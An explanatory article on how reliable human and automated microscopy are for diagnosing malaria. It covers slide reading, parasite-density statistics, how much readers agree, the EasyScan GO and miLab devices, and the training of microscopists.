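# The Reliability of Automated and Human Microscopy in Malaria Diagnosis

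## What is a malaria slide reading, and what would make it reliable?

Malaria is an infection of the red blood cells by *Plasmodium* parasites, which mosquitoes carry from person to person. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were 282 million cases and about 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of the deaths in sub-Saharan Africa (cited in Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe et al., 2026, *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*). Fever is usually the first sign, but most fevers have some other cause even where malaria is common, so WHO recommends testing for parasites before treatment. A missed infection can kill, and a false positive wastes drugs and leaves the real illness untreated.

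Many clinics now use rapid test strips, which detect parasite proteins. The older method is microscopy, in which a trained person, here called a reader, searches stained blood for the parasites themselves. Microscopy also gives the species and number of parasites, which strips show only crudely or not at all. Its weakness is its dependence on the reader, and WHO's online guidance *Microscopy* calls the quality of microscopic diagnosis "frequently inadequate". Automated microscopes, which scan a slide and use image-analysis software to find, count and classify parasites, are the proposed remedy. Whether they solve the problem depends on what "reliable" means, since it can mean giving the same answer each time or giving the right one.

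### From finger prick to result

A health worker takes blood from a finger prick or a vein and makes two films on one glass slide. For research laboratories, WHO's *Microscopy for the detection, identification and quantification of malaria parasites* (2015) specifies 6 µL for the thick film, spread over a circle 12 mm across, and 2–3 µL for the thin film, spread until the red cells lie in a single layer. The worker dips the thin film in methanol to fix it, so its cells keep their shape. The thick film must stay unfixed so that the water-based stain can burst the red cells and clear their haemoglobin, which lets the reader see through many layers of blood at once.

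The stain is Giemsa, a dye mixture that turns white-cell nuclei deep purple and makes parasites visible against a pale background. The slow method takes 40–50 minutes in a 3% solution. Preparation can introduce errors before anyone looks at the slide. Unfiltered stain leaves deposits, too much heat fixes the thick film, and staining washes off some parasites. Stain deposits, dirt and cell debris that a reader might mistake for parasites are called artefacts.

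The reader then puts a drop of oil on the thick film and examines it at 1,000-fold magnification, one field of view at a time, left to right and back again. WHO's *Microscopy examination of thick and thin blood films* (2016) requires at least 100 fields before the reader reports that no parasites were seen. If the reader finds parasites, they examine 100 more fields in case a second species is present. Five species infect humans, and *P. falciparum* is the most dangerous. The reader identifies the species on the thin film, because only the thin film shows the shape of the parasite and of the cell around it.

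With a common eyepiece, a hundred microscope fields contain about 0.17 µL of blood. At 5 parasites per µL, those fields would hold fewer than one parasite on average, and a flawless reader would find none about 43% of the time. Some disagreement between readings is therefore due to chance.

Last comes the parasite density, the estimated number of parasites per µL of blood. Nobody measures the volume under the lens directly. The reader counts parasites and white cells together and uses the white cells as a ruler:

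parasite density = (parasites counted ÷ white cells counted) × 8,000

The standard formula assumes 8,000 white cells per µL of blood, so a reader who counts 50 parasites against 500 white cells reports 800 parasites per µL. That assumption can be badly wrong. *Evaluation of an automated microscope using machine learning* (Rees-Channer, Bachman and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 5,430 white cells per µL among the travellers it tested in London. With that figure, the same count gives 543 parasites per µL, so the standard formula overestimates by almost half even if the reader makes no mistake. In research, WHO wants readers to use the patient's own white-cell count where there is one.

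In heavy infections the thick film becomes too crowded to count, so above roughly 16,000 parasites per µL the reader switches to the thin film. The reader counts infected cells among at least 2,000 red cells and multiplies the infected fraction by 5 million, the assumed number of red cells per µL. One infected cell in 2,000 corresponds to 2,500 parasites per µL, so the thin film is poorly suited to counting light infections.

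### The same answer and the right answer

Researchers judge a test by comparing it with a reference standard, a result they agree to treat as true. For malaria, the standard is usually expert microscopy or PCR, which detects parasite DNA and finds infections with too few parasites to see under a microscope. Sensitivity is the share of infected samples that test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected samples that test negative. Accuracy is the share of all samples classified correctly when the result is yes or no, and how close the result is to the true parasite density when it is a count.

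Consistency needs separate measures. Repeatability is agreement between readings of one slide by the same reader or device, and reproducibility is agreement between different readers, devices or laboratories.

Readings can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a reader trained only on pictures of *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax* is given ten slides of *P. ovale*, a rarer species, and labels them all "vivax". If the reader does the same when the slides come back in a different order, repeatability is perfect. If a colleague trained on the same pictures also labels them all "vivax", reproducibility is perfect too. WHO asks for outside checks on slides partly because a laboratory cannot catch an error that all its readers share. Software can have the same fault. The automated microscope in the London study uses *P. vivax* as its default for anything that is not *P. falciparum*, and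 it labelled every such infection *P. vivax*.

The usual statistic for agreement on yes-or-no calls is kappa, which corrects for luck. Two readers who each call 90% of slides negative, without looking at them, will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa takes the observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ that chance alone would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 0 for the two inattentive readers and 1 for perfect agreement. One of the routine readers in the Ghanaian study by Addae and colleagues called 62 of 104 PCR-positive samples positive and 190 of 196 PCR-negative samples negative, so pₒ is 252 ÷ 300, or 0.84. The reader called 22.7% of samples positive, while 34.7% were positive by PCR, so pₑ is about 0.58 and kappa is about 0.62.

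Kappa measures how well two sets of results agree, so it reflects correctness only when one set comes from the reference standard. It also depends on the proportion of people in the sample who are infected. If the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, worked where 5% of samples were infected, agreement with PCR would rise to 95% but kappa would fall to about 0.52. Kappas from places with very different malaria prevalence are therefore hard to compare.

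Parasite counts need a different measure of agreement. Errors in parasite density grow in proportion to the density, so a reader who doubles the true count is off by 100 parasites per microlitre when the density is 100 and by 10,000 when it is 10,000. Researchers therefore compare base-10 logarithms of the counts, where a factor of two is always a difference of 0.30. They calculate the difference between two measurements of each sample, and the average of these differences is the bias. The limits of agreement are 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below the bias, and about 95% of the differences lie between them. If the limits are −0.5 and +0.5, one count is between about a third of the other and three times the other in about 95% of samples.

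Agreement depends on how wide the limits of agreement are and whether they centre on zero. A device that always reported exactly half the true density would have very narrow limits, but they would centre on −0.30 on a log10 scale. The share of points inside the limits carries almost no information, because the method places about 95% of them there whatever the data. Addae and colleagues wrongly cite a share above 98% as a sign of strong concordance.

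### WHO's grades for readers

WHO grades slide readers with an examination. The version in its *Malaria Microscopy Quality Assurance Manual* (2016) uses 42 slides to test detection and species identification, and another 14 to test parasite counting. Of the 42, 20 are negative and 22 carry light infections of 80–200 parasites per µL. Candidates get ten minutes a slide. Research laboratories use the same grading scale but a larger set of slides. They also limit false positives, because one false positive during follow-up in a drug trial can look like a treatment failure.

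| WHO competence level | Detection | Species | Counts within 25% of true value | False positives (research grades only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expert) | 90% or more | 90% or more | 50% or more | up to 2.5% |
| 2 | 80–89% | 80–89% | 40–49% | up to 5% |
| 3 | 70–79% | 70–79% | 30–39% | up to 10% |
| 4 | below 70% | below 70% | below 30% | up to 20% |

The counting standard allows an expert to miss the 25% band on half the slides, and chance explains a good part of that allowance. At 200 parasites per µL, a reader counting against 500 white cells should find 12.5 parasites on average, and random variation alone would put even a perfect reader outside the band about four times in ten.

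Ordinary readers fall well short of level 1. *Performance of a malaria microscopy image analysis slide reading device* (Prescott, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) reports that 101 readers had a combined score of 80% on detection, 36% on species and 25% on counts. The lowest mark decides the grade, so these results are level 4. The examination uses clean, well-stained slides, so WHO distinguishes competence, which is what a reader can do, from performance, which is how correct the reader's results are in routine work.

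### Two kinds of automated microscope

EasyScan GO, a scanning microscope made by Motic with software from Global Health Labs, reads the Giemsa-stained slides that clinics already make. Rees-Channer and colleagues describe how it works. The device photographs 100 fields of the thick film, each at five depths because the parasites do not all lie in one plane of focus. A fast program picks out objects that might be parasites, including too many rather than too few. Two neural networks, programs that learn visual features from labelled images, then sort these candidates into young "ring" forms, later stages and artefacts. Another module counts the white cells.

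The software also has to turn a count of suspected parasites into a diagnosis. It mistakes some artefacts for parasites even on clean blood, so if any count above zero were called positive, nearly every patient would be. The developers therefore set a noise threshold, the number of suspected parasites per white cell that a slide must exceed to be called positive, aiming for 90% specificity. Suppose clean slides usually yield three false parasites per 1,000 white cells and the threshold is six. An infection of 8 parasites per µL adds about one more per 1,000 white cells, so the slide is still called negative. Scanning more blood would not help much, because it adds artefacts as well as parasites.

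To identify the species, the software compares ring forms with later stages. The later stages of *P. falciparum* stick to the walls of small blood vessels and seldom appear in a blood sample, so a film with almost nothing but rings suggests that species. Otherwise, the device examines the thin film, where another network classifies each parasite and a weighted vote determines the species. The report includes small pictures of the most suspicious objects for a person to check.

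miLab, made by the South Korean company Noul, takes over the slide-making too. The operator puts 5 µL of blood into a cartridge. The machine smears a thin film, fixes it, and stains it by pressing dye-soaked gel patches onto the cells. It then scans about 200,000 red cells and reports a result in 15–25 minutes, with under two minutes of human work. Its density formula is the thin-film one: infected cells divided by red cells, times 5 million.

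miLab's design removes a large source of variation, since no one mixes stain or spreads blood by hand, but it also gives up the thick film. Addae and colleagues contrast miLab's 200,000 red cells with the 2,000–5,000 that a reader examines, but that range is for a thin-film count. A reader who searches 100 thick-film fields examines blood that contained more than 800,000 red cells, minus any parasites that washed off. One infected cell in 200,000 equals 25 parasites per µL, and one in 300,000, the machine's maximum, equals about 17. The lowest density in the Ghanaian study, 9 per µL, is hard to reconcile with these figures.

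### The case for automation

The argument for these machines comes down to four claims:

1. An automated microscope does not tire.
2. Its results do not vary as those of human readers do.
3. It does away with the long training that a good reader needs.
4. It works at a new site as it is.

Addae and colleagues make the strongest claims about fatigue and variation, writing that miLab's processing "eliminates observer fatigue and inter-operator variability". They add that the results still depend on well-prepared and well-stained smears. Rees-Channer and colleagues also list freedom from fatigue and reproducible results among the benefits, and say that wide deployment could ease the shortage of trained experts. Few authors state outright that a device will work anywhere without changes, but a plan for wide deployment depends on this being true.

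The London authors also list drawbacks. Neural networks need a great deal of training data, films made in clinics vary widely, and complex hardware has to survive difficult conditions. Software is less adaptable than a skilled technician. They describe the algorithms' "notorious brittleness in the face of novel presentations", such as slides from a new site.

Software does not tire, but how much this helps depends on how many errors human tiredness causes and on whether the machine makes fewer errors than a tired reader. A fixed program gives the same answer each time it reads the same image, but a second scan of the same slide is a new image and may get a different answer. A repeatable answer may also be wrong. Automation moves part of the training burden from the clinic to the developer. Experts had to label the parasites on the more than 500 slides from 12 countries used to train EasyScan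 GO. Few of those slides held *P. ovale* or *P. malariae*, which is probably why, according to the London study, the device could not tell them from *P. vivax*.

The claim about new sites depends on the noise threshold. A threshold of six false parasites per 1,000 white cells suits the laboratories whose slides the developers used to set it. But if a new laboratory's stain leaves more deposit and its parasite-free slides yield eight, the same software will consistently call healthy patients infected.

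## How much do human readers disagree about the same slide?

The case for automation rests on human results varying a great deal, but how much they vary depends on what the reader has to decide. Experienced readers mostly agree on whether a slide contains parasites, unless the infection is light. They agree much less on how many, and a twofold difference between two good readers is common.

### Several people count the same blood

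*Reader technique as a source of variability in determining malaria parasite density* (O'Meara, Barcus and colleagues, 2006) is the largest comparison of experts. The team took blood from 35 donors, most of them malaria patients in Cambodia and Indonesia, and made up to 150 slides from each donation. Readers from 13 countries, all with a reputation for skill, each received one slide per donor, without instructions on how to count. Between 24 and 27 readers reported on each donation, giving 895 readings. The standard deviation of the reported densities ranged from 30% to 250% of the mean, with a median of 58%, so for a typical donation averaging 1,000 parasites per µL, it was about 580.

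No two of these readers saw the same slide, so part of the spread comes from differences between slides. O'Meara and colleagues could not measure that part, but they cite data from Peru and Thailand, where one person's readings of two slides from the same blood differed by 8–17% on average, much less than 58%.

*Inter-rater reliability of malaria parasite counts and comparison of methods* (Bowers, Bell and colleagues, 2009) compared readers who used the same technique. Seven experienced readers at four laboratories, in Cambodia, the Philippines, the United States and Britain, counted parasites in blood from 31 Cambodian patients with *P. falciparum*. They all counted against 500 white cells on the thick film and used each patient's measured white-cell count. About 95% of the counts fell between 0.54 and 1.84 times the readers' geometric mean for that sample (the average that suits ratios).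 Two readers can differ from the mean in opposite directions, so the ratio between their counts has a wider range, which works out at about 0.43 to 2.35.

The fixed technique probably explains some of the improvement on O'Meara's figures. But none of these samples averaged below about 300 parasites per µL, and readers in the field laboratory recounted whenever results differed by more than 20%.

One of the seven readers counted every sample twice, in Cambodia and later in London. On thick films, her second counts differed from her first about as much as they differed from other people's. The type of blood may explain some of that difference, since she used finger-prick blood in Cambodia and treated blood from a vein in London. Her two counts agreed far better with the Earle–Perez method, in which the reader spreads a measured volume of blood in a rectangle and counts parasites in bands across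 it, without needing to count white cells. Although she was more consistent with this method, its counts varied slightly more between readers than the thick-film counts did, from 0.48 to 2.10 times the mean.

Surveys of whole populations, where many infections are light, produce wider ranges. Billo, Diakité and colleagues (2013), in *Inter-observer agreement according to malaria parasite density*, describe a study by Kilian and colleagues in which four experienced readers re-read 711 thick films. The second count was 0.12 to 10 times the first, and the range narrowed to 0.2–3.6 above 500 parasites per µL. The average difference was close to zero, and the two rounds of reading gave almost the same estimate of how many people were infected. Because errors in both directions cancel out over 711 people, a survey team can use such counts to compare villages, but a doctor cannot rely on them to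 tell whether one patient's parasite density has halved since yesterday.

### How much of this is chance?

A faultless reader, who recognises every parasite and never counts an artefact, still misses WHO's 25% band on about four slides in ten at 200 parasites per µL. Parasites lie at random across a good film, so the number in the fields the reader happens to choose will vary. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k parasites when the expected number is λ:

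P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With 500 white cells λ is 12.5, and the band runs from 10 to 15 parasites. The probabilities for k = 10 to k = 15 add up to 0.60. The odds improve quickly with density:

| True density (parasites per µL) | Faultless reader within 25%, counting 200 white cells | Faultless reader within 25%, counting 500 white cells |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 60% |
| 500 | 60% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 96% |
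| 2,000 | 92% | over 99% |

Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of parasites counted, so halving it requires examining four times as much blood. At 200 parasites per µL, a reader would need to count parasites against roughly 1,700 white cells to get within 25% of the true density nine times in ten. Dhorda, Ba and colleagues (2020) simulated this error by computer in *Towards harmonization of microscopy methods for malaria clinical research studies*. At the same density, 90% of single readings fell between 112 and 300 parasites per µL when counted against 500 white cells, and between 76 and 355 when counted against 200.

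Alexander, Schellenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing agreement between malaria slide density readings*, applied the same reasoning to how much disagreement is acceptable. A fixed percentage limit is too strict for light infections, where counts of 1 and 2 differ by a factor of two but the difference isn't meaningful, and a fixed limit on the number of parasites is too strict for heavy infections. They instead compared the square roots of the two counts, because chance makes square roots vary by about the same amount at every density. Each square root has a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between two has a variance of 0.5, and 95% of differences should lie within 1.96 × √0.5, or 1.39.

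Alexander and colleagues judge whether two readers' parasite counts are discrepant by comparing the square roots of the counts. Counts of 25 and 36 have square roots of 5 and 6, and a difference of 1 does not need investigating, even though the reported densities, counted against 500 white cells, would be 400 and 576 per µL. The square roots of 16 and 36 differ by 2, which would seldom happen by chance alone. If one reader finds no parasites, the other has to find at least three for the readings to be called discrepant.

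Readers disagree by much more than chance would explain. Alexander and colleagues analysed 1,564 thick films from a survey in north-eastern Tanzania, each read by two people who counted against 200 white cells. At an average density of 2,000 parasites per µL, chance alone would produce differences of up to about 780 per µL. The limits of agreement were −2,800 and +2,500, so one reader might report 3,600 where the other reported 800. In a second Tanzanian data set, which compared clinic staff with a central laboratory, the limits were −8,600 and +5,200, wide enough to include a slide on which the clinic found no parasites and the laboratory found 8,000 per µL.

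Chance is therefore a minor cause of disagreement at these densities, and also among O'Meara's experts. Repeated counts by a reader who made no mistakes, each using 200 white cells in blood with 1,500 parasites per µL, would have a standard deviation below 20% of the mean, about a third of the typical spread in that study.

### Light infections, and the difference between finding and counting

Readers disagree less as parasite density rises, and one reader's repeat readings also vary less, according to *Sources of variability in determining malaria parasite density by microscopy* (2005), which drew on clinics in Peru and Thailand. The decline seems to be steepest at low densities, since Bowers and colleagues, whose samples all averaged at least 300 parasites per µL, found that the proportional scatter hardly changed with density.

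In a study by Billo and colleagues, experienced readers who did not know the first results re-examined 932 thick films from children aged up to 10 in Bancoumana, a village in Mali.

| First reading (parasites per µL) | Slides | Second reading: none | Second reading: 1–100 | Second reading: over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 493 | 1 | 12 |
| 1–100 | 268 | 110 | 96 | 62 |
| Over 100 | 158 | 5 | 8 | 145 |

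The two readings fell in the same band for 97% of the slides first read as negative and 92% of those first read as over 100 per µL, but only 36% of those in between. The overall weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79. Billo and colleagues call this excellent, but it does not show how poor the agreement was in the middle band.

That middle row is partly a result of how density was calculated. Readers counted parasites against 300 white cells and multiplied by 25, so "1–100 per µL" meant one to four parasites, and a fifth moved the slide into the top band.

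Chance is a less likely explanation for the 110 slides on which the second reader found nothing. The protocol required readers to search 1,000 white cells, or about 0.13 µL of blood, before calling a slide negative. If the second readers did so, chance would produce 41% negatives only if the infections averaged about 7 parasites per µL. Either these infections were very light, or some of the first readers' parasites were artefacts, or the second readers missed parasites that were there. Without PCR, nobody can tell which. The 12 slides that went from negative to over 100 per µL must reflect mistakes in reading, recording or labelling, because that much blood would contain at least 13 parasites on average and a faultless reader would almost never see none.

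Two perfect readers who search different fields of the same slide can disagree about whether it is positive when the infection is light, because parasites may appear in only one reader's fields. They disagree most often, half the time, when each has a 50% chance of seeing no parasites. For a search of 100 fields, that happens at about 4 parasites per µL.

Detecting parasites and counting them go wrong in different ways, so a good score on one is a poor guide to the other. At the Aristide Le Dantec University Hospital in Dakar, the microscopists in *Quality assessment of malaria microscopic diagnosis* agreed completely on all eight slides they had to classify only as positive or negative. When they had to estimate parasite density, agreement was below 50% on four of six slides. Two readers can both correctly diagnose malaria and still differ threefold in their counts. That difference matters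 little for deciding whether to treat, but a great deal for judging whether a drug is working.

*Inter-rater Variability in Malaria Microscopy at the LEKMA Hospital, Ghana* (Bekoe, Allotey and colleagues, 2020) appears to contradict the rule that readers disagree less as parasite density rises. The study compared two groups of hospital staff with two WHO level 1 readers on slides from 200 positive samples. The groups' average densities, 7,151 and 6,664 per µL, were close to the experts' 6,565. But kappa between the groups dropped from 0.82 at a density cut-off of 1,000 per µL to 0.40 at 30,000.

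This is weak evidence. The percentages that Bekoe and colleagues list at the six cut-offs add up to 100 for each group, so they seem to describe density bands rather than the share of samples above each cut-off. Two readers who report 19,500 and 20,500 for the same slide would then count as disagreeing.

Two other figures from the hospital need the same caution. Bekoe and colleagues report that staff with recent refresher training gave counts 0.15 to 8 times those of staff without it. The trained staff read the first 50 slides in each group and the others read the next 50, so the range appears to compare different patients. They also put one group's counts at 0.88 to 1.20 times the other's, a narrower range than chance should allow. With the average of about 190 parasites and 212 white cells counted per slide, chance alone would make the ratio between two faultless readers' counts on separate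 slides vary from about 0.76 to 1.32. Alexander and colleagues regard limits narrower than chance allows as a sign that readers knew each other's results, though a calculation error could also produce them.

### Which causes could a machine remove?

An automated microscope can reduce chance error by examining more blood than a human reader, but this advantage depends on the type of film the reader uses. miLab scans 200,000 red cells, which come from 0.04 µL of blood. At 200 parasites per µL, that volume contains an average of 8 infected cells, fewer than the 12.5 parasites a reader would expect on a thick film. In a heavy infection of 20,000 parasites per µL, a reader who checks 2,000 red cells on a thin film would expect 8 infected cells, while miLab would scan about 800. The chance error would be about 35% for the reader and 3.5% for miLab.

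Uneven films add to the variation. Counting parasites against white cells is reliable only if the white cells are spread evenly. One of O'Meara's microscopists counted 8,897 parasites and 424 white cells in 30 fields of a single thick film and found the white cells much more unevenly distributed than the parasites. The white-cell method gave 168,000 parasites per µL, while a calculation from the volume of blood per field gave 138,000. A machine that scans a clinic's own slides is affected by the same unevenness, although it can average over more fields. A machine that spreads its own films removes the differences between the people who make slides, provided that it spreads every film equally well.

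Differences in counting technique are the easiest for software to eliminate, because it counts the same way every time. When O'Meara's readers chose how many white cells to count against, they used as few as 3 and as many as 8,600, with a median of 203. Those who counted more white cells got results closer to the group average.

Some reading habits also bias results in one direction. Dhorda and colleagues warn about readers who search field by field and start counting white cells only after finding the first parasite. If they count 200 white cells, the lowest density they can report is 40 parasites per µL, however light the infection. O'Meara and colleagues had one microscopist examine the whole thick film on two slides from the same donor. He found 57 and 49 parasites, or about 10 and 8 per µL, whereas the original readers had reported 80 and 0 per µL.

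O'Meara and colleagues attribute this largely to which fields the readers happened to choose. Starting the count at a parasite could also have contributed. A density of 80 parasites per µL corresponds to two parasites per 200 white cells. At a true density of 10 per µL, a reader who starts at a random field would count two or more about 3% of the time. A reader who starts at a parasite needs only one more, and would find it 22% of the time.

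Thick films lose between 30% and 90% of their parasites during staining, according to studies that Dhorda and colleagues cite, and the layers of blood hide others. Bowers and colleagues found thick-film counts 26% lower on average than thin-film counts of the same blood. All thick-film readers share this error, so they can agree closely on a density that is a quarter too low. Software that reads thick films undercounts for the same reason. miLab avoids the loss because it uses a thin, fixed film.

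The remaining source of disagreement is the reader's judgement. A reader may overlook a parasite or mistake an artefact for one, and dirty slides make both errors more likely. *Malaria microscopy evaluation and quality assurance in rural clinics* (Schultz, Towett and colleagues, 2026) reports that in rural Kenyan clinics, expert readers noted that artefacts or debris often masked parasites on 34% of slides. Studies of agreement cannot show how many errors are missed parasites and how many are misread artefacts, because two readers who disagree may both be wrong. A machine replaces many people's judgement with one program, so any remaining errors will be the same in every clinic that uses it.

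### Two readers and a tie-breaker

Research studies usually deal with disagreement by having more than one person read a slide. Under WHO's 2015 research procedure, two qualified readers examine a slide independently, each blind to the other's result. The readers must double-read at least 20% of a study's slides if they all hold level 1 or 2, and every slide otherwise. If the first two readers disagree, a third, also blind, examines the slide.

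The third result settles each kind of conflict differently:

- On whether parasites are present, the third reader's answer decides.
- On species, the third reader has to match one of the first two. If there is no match, all three discuss the slide until at least two agree.
- On density, if the third count is acceptably close to only one of the others, the final figure is the average of those two. If it is close to both or to neither, the final figure is the average of all three.

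Deciding whether two densities conflict is the difficult part, and research teams use different rules. *Therapeutic efficacy of artemether–lumefantrine in North-Eastern states of India* used a third reader when the two densities differed by more than 25%. The threshold was a difference of 50% of the lower count in *Improving the field accuracy of a malaria diagnostic algorithm*, and a twofold difference in *Risk factor for gametocyte carriage and gametocytemia*. Counts of 12 and 20 parasites would go to a third reader under the first two rules but not the third, though by the square-root test their difference is compatible with chance. Fixed percentages also lead to unnecessary third readings, because two faultless readers who each expect 25 parasites will differ by more than 25% over a third of the time.

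WHO's procedure uses the Obare rule, which calculates how likely the two densities would be if both were random draws from a distribution with their average. If the probability is below 10% and at least one density is above 200 per µL, the slide goes to a third reader. When both densities are 200 or lower, the difference does not matter as long as both readers found parasites. The rule is named after Peter Obare of the Kenya Medical Research Institute, whose idea became a free spreadsheet, according to the WorldWide Antimalarial Resistance Network's *New calculator to support malaria research microscopy*. Addae and colleagues used the rule in Ghana to decide when their two routine readers needed a level 1 expert.

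Dhorda and colleagues tested the rule on simulated pairs of readings that differed only by chance. With 500 white cells, it required an unnecessary third reading in about 2% of pairs at 200 parasites per µL, 3% at 1,000 and 17% at 16,000. With 200 white cells, the figures were 13%, 15% and 37%. The rate probably rises because the rule allows for chance error in the parasite count but not in the white cell count. At 16,000 per µL, a reader who counts 500 white cells also counts about 1,000 parasites, and the chance error is 4.5% for the white cells but only 3% for the parasites. The unnecessary readings take time but do little harm to the results.

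Tie-breaking removes false positives much better than it recovers missed infections. Suppose each reader wrongly calls 2.5% of clean slides positive, the most that WHO allows a research expert, and their errors are independent. Two readers and a tie-breaker would then call only about 0.2% of clean slides positive. In practice the gain is smaller, because more than one reader can mistake a convincing artefact for a parasite.

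If three faultless readers each search a different 100 fields of a slide with 5 parasites per µL, one reader alone finds the infection 57% of the time. Two readers with a tie-breaker find it only 61% of the time, although at least one of the three would see a parasite 92% of the time. If the third reader finds nothing, that is no evidence that the first reader was wrong. For light infections, Alexander and colleagues suggest that the reader instead ask a colleague to check whether the object under the lens is a parasite.

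## What does it take to train human readers and keep them accurate?

A small clinic with one or two readers cannot send a doubtful slide to another reader to settle it, so its diagnoses depend on how well those readers were trained, how often they practise, and what stain and microscope they have. Training courses improve both the detection and the counting of parasites within days, but counting accuracy starts so low that more than half of readers' counts are still off by over 25% afterwards. It is less certain how long the gains last, because few researchers have retested the same readers months later.

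### Routine practice in Siaya

Schultz and colleagues studied routine malaria microscopy at 29 randomly chosen public facilities in Siaya County, western Kenya, where malaria is common. Between January and July 2024, staff prepared and read a slide from each of 1,494 patients, and an expert then re-read it on the facility's own microscope. Staff and expert agreed on 91% of slides. Agreement ranged from 55% to 100% between facilities, though the lowest figure comes from only 11 slides. When a second expert read the same slides at a central laboratory, the two experts agreed on 93%, only slightly more than the staff and the first expert.

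Clinic staff stained and read one slide from each patient and sent the other unstained to the central laboratory, which stained it with quality-checked reagents and read it as the reference standard. Against that standard, clinic staff had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 92%. Experts re-reading the clinic-stained slides reached a sensitivity of only 79% on the clinic's microscope and 76% in the laboratory, with 95% specificity both times. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the slides rather than the readers.

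| Parasites per µL on the laboratory-stained slide | Infections | Clinic reported negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| 100–999 | 85 | 47 (55%) |
| 1,000–9,999 | 139 | 33 (24%) |
| 10,000 or more | 287 | 26 (9%) |

Nearly half of the missed infections had at least 1,000 parasites per µL. At that density, 100 fields should contain about 170 parasites, so chance doesn't explain why readers missed them. Poor staining could be the cause, or a mix-up between two patients' slides. In the three months before the visits, 18 of the 29 facilities had run out of Giemsa stain for at least a week, and 15 had run out of the filter papers that keep deposits out of the stain. An automated microscope that scans a clinic's own slides would have the same problems.

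Parasite density was the only factor significantly linked to accuracy. Readers with a degree did no better than readers with a diploma, and hospitals did not significantly outperform dispensaries. The survey provided little evidence about recent training, because only 3 of the 29 facilities had a reader who had attended a course in the previous three years. None of the facilities belonged to an external quality-assurance scheme, in which outside experts regularly check a laboratory's slides.

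### A large difference between trained and untrained readers

Odhiambo, Buff and colleagues (2017), in *Factors associated with malaria microscopy diagnostic performance following a pilot quality-assurance programme*, found a much stronger link between training and diagnostic performance. They surveyed 42 public facilities in parts of Kenya where malaria is rare. Half had joined a seven-month pilot programme in 2013, in which visiting officers checked slides and coached staff. The team randomly picked 18 stored thick films from each facility (756 in total), nine positive and nine negative where there were enough positives. Two experts read every film without knowing the facility's result or each other's, and a third settled the nine disagreements.

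Clinic readers had called 204 films positive, and the experts called 103 positive. Readers who had attended a microscopy course within the past year were right on 96.7% of their slides, and the others on 66.8%. Kappa against the experts was 0.80 in the pilot facilities and 0.35 elsewhere. The two kinds of support seemed to work best together:

- Recently trained readers in pilot facilities had 97% sensitivity and 100% specificity.
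- Recently trained readers elsewhere had 69% sensitivity and 98% specificity.
- Readers without recent training performed the same whether or not their facility was in the pilot.

At least five years' experience also went with better results, while daily workload had no significant effect.

Odhiambo and colleagues report a "prevalence ratio" of 13.8 for recent training, adjusted for other factors, but this figure can only be an odds ratio. Recently trained readers got about 30 slides right for every one they got wrong, and the others got two right for every one wrong. The raw odds ratio is therefore about 15, while the trained readers' accuracy was only 1.45 times that of the others.

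Even this smaller ratio probably overstates the effect of a course. Nobody tested the readers beforehand, and managers may have sent their better staff for training. The pilot officers worked in facilities near their own workplaces that could already perform microscopy. Readers in pilot facilities were three times as likely to have worked where malaria is common (63% against 21%), which could explain some of their skill. Facilities knew the survey was coming and stored the slides themselves, so they may have kept the ones they felt sure of.

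The sampling also makes the specificity of the facilities outside the pilot, measured at 80%, lower than it is in everyday work. Positive slides are uncommon in these areas, so taking up to half the sample from slides that the clinic had called positive brings in an unusually large number of false positives.

*Evaluation of a laboratory quality assurance pilot programme for malaria diagnostics* (Wanja, Achilla and colleagues, 2017) reports much less encouraging results from the same pilot, collected while it ran. Officers made four one-day visits to each of 80 facilities. By the end, more facilities used the recommended stain (84%, up from 33%) and checked their stain against known positive slides (59%, up from 18%), but diagnostic accuracy did not improve overall. Agreement with a reference laboratory (kappa) was 0.50 in July, 0.66 in November and 0.48 in December. Specificity rose from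 88% to 98%, but sensitivity fell from 96% to 53%.

The December sensitivity is based on 15 positive slides, of which staff found 8, and was measured during a health workers' strike and a wave of staff changes. But the visiting officers, the supposed experts, found only 9 of the 15, and coaching can't raise readers much above the coach's own level. Gains from visits were also small in a larger programme. *Can Outreach Training and Supportive Supervision Improve Competency in Malaria Service Delivery?* cites an analysis of 1,037 facilities in seven countries, where scores on a microscopy checklist started at 85.7% and rose by 3.6% after three visits.

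### What happens on a course

Kenyan and US Army researchers opened a training centre in Kisumu, western Kenya, in 2004. *Establishing a malaria diagnostics centre of excellence in Kisumu, Kenya* (Ohrt, Obare and colleagues, 2007) describes its twelve-day course for working readers. Participants take a test on the second day and get individual help with the weaknesses it reveals. They then make and stain slides, practise telling parasites from artefacts, identify species, search for light infections and count parasites. They also compare their own laboratory's written procedures with the centre's, and each laboratory receives 50 practice slides.

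The main test has 30 slides. Eleven have 50–660 parasites per µL and the other 19 have none. The trainers added bacteria and fungi to about a third of the parasite-free slides to imitate artefacts. The 77 participants in the reported long courses were experienced, and 47 of them worked in research. Their average sensitivity rose from 77% to 91% and their specificity from 76% to 93%. A group of 23 who had done well then took a four-day refresher and finished with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

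Before training, participants called 26% of contaminated parasite-free slides positive, and 18% of uncontaminated ones. After training, the figures were 8% and 6%. Most of the false positives therefore had little to do with the added dirt. The course made participants less likely to report parasites on fairly clean slides.

The final test used the same 30 slides, renumbered, so some of the gain may come from participants remembering them. This matters most for the refresher, where participants discussed the first test's slides with their trainers before taking the test again. Ohrt and colleagues say it is not yet known whether classroom gains carry over to the field.

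In larger programmes, the skills improve unevenly. MalariaCare's *Universal Diagnosis and Treatment to Improve Maternal and Child Health* reports on 1,778 people who took US government-funded refresher courses in 12 countries between 2012 and 2017. Average scores rose from 72% to 86% for detecting parasites, from 34% to 54% for naming the species, and from 17% to 41% for counts within 25% of the true value. Two-thirds of participants reached the equivalent of WHO's top two grades in detection, but only 13% did so in species identification. MalariaCare attributes the low species scores to lack of practice, because readers rarely see other species where nearly every infection is *P. falciparum*.

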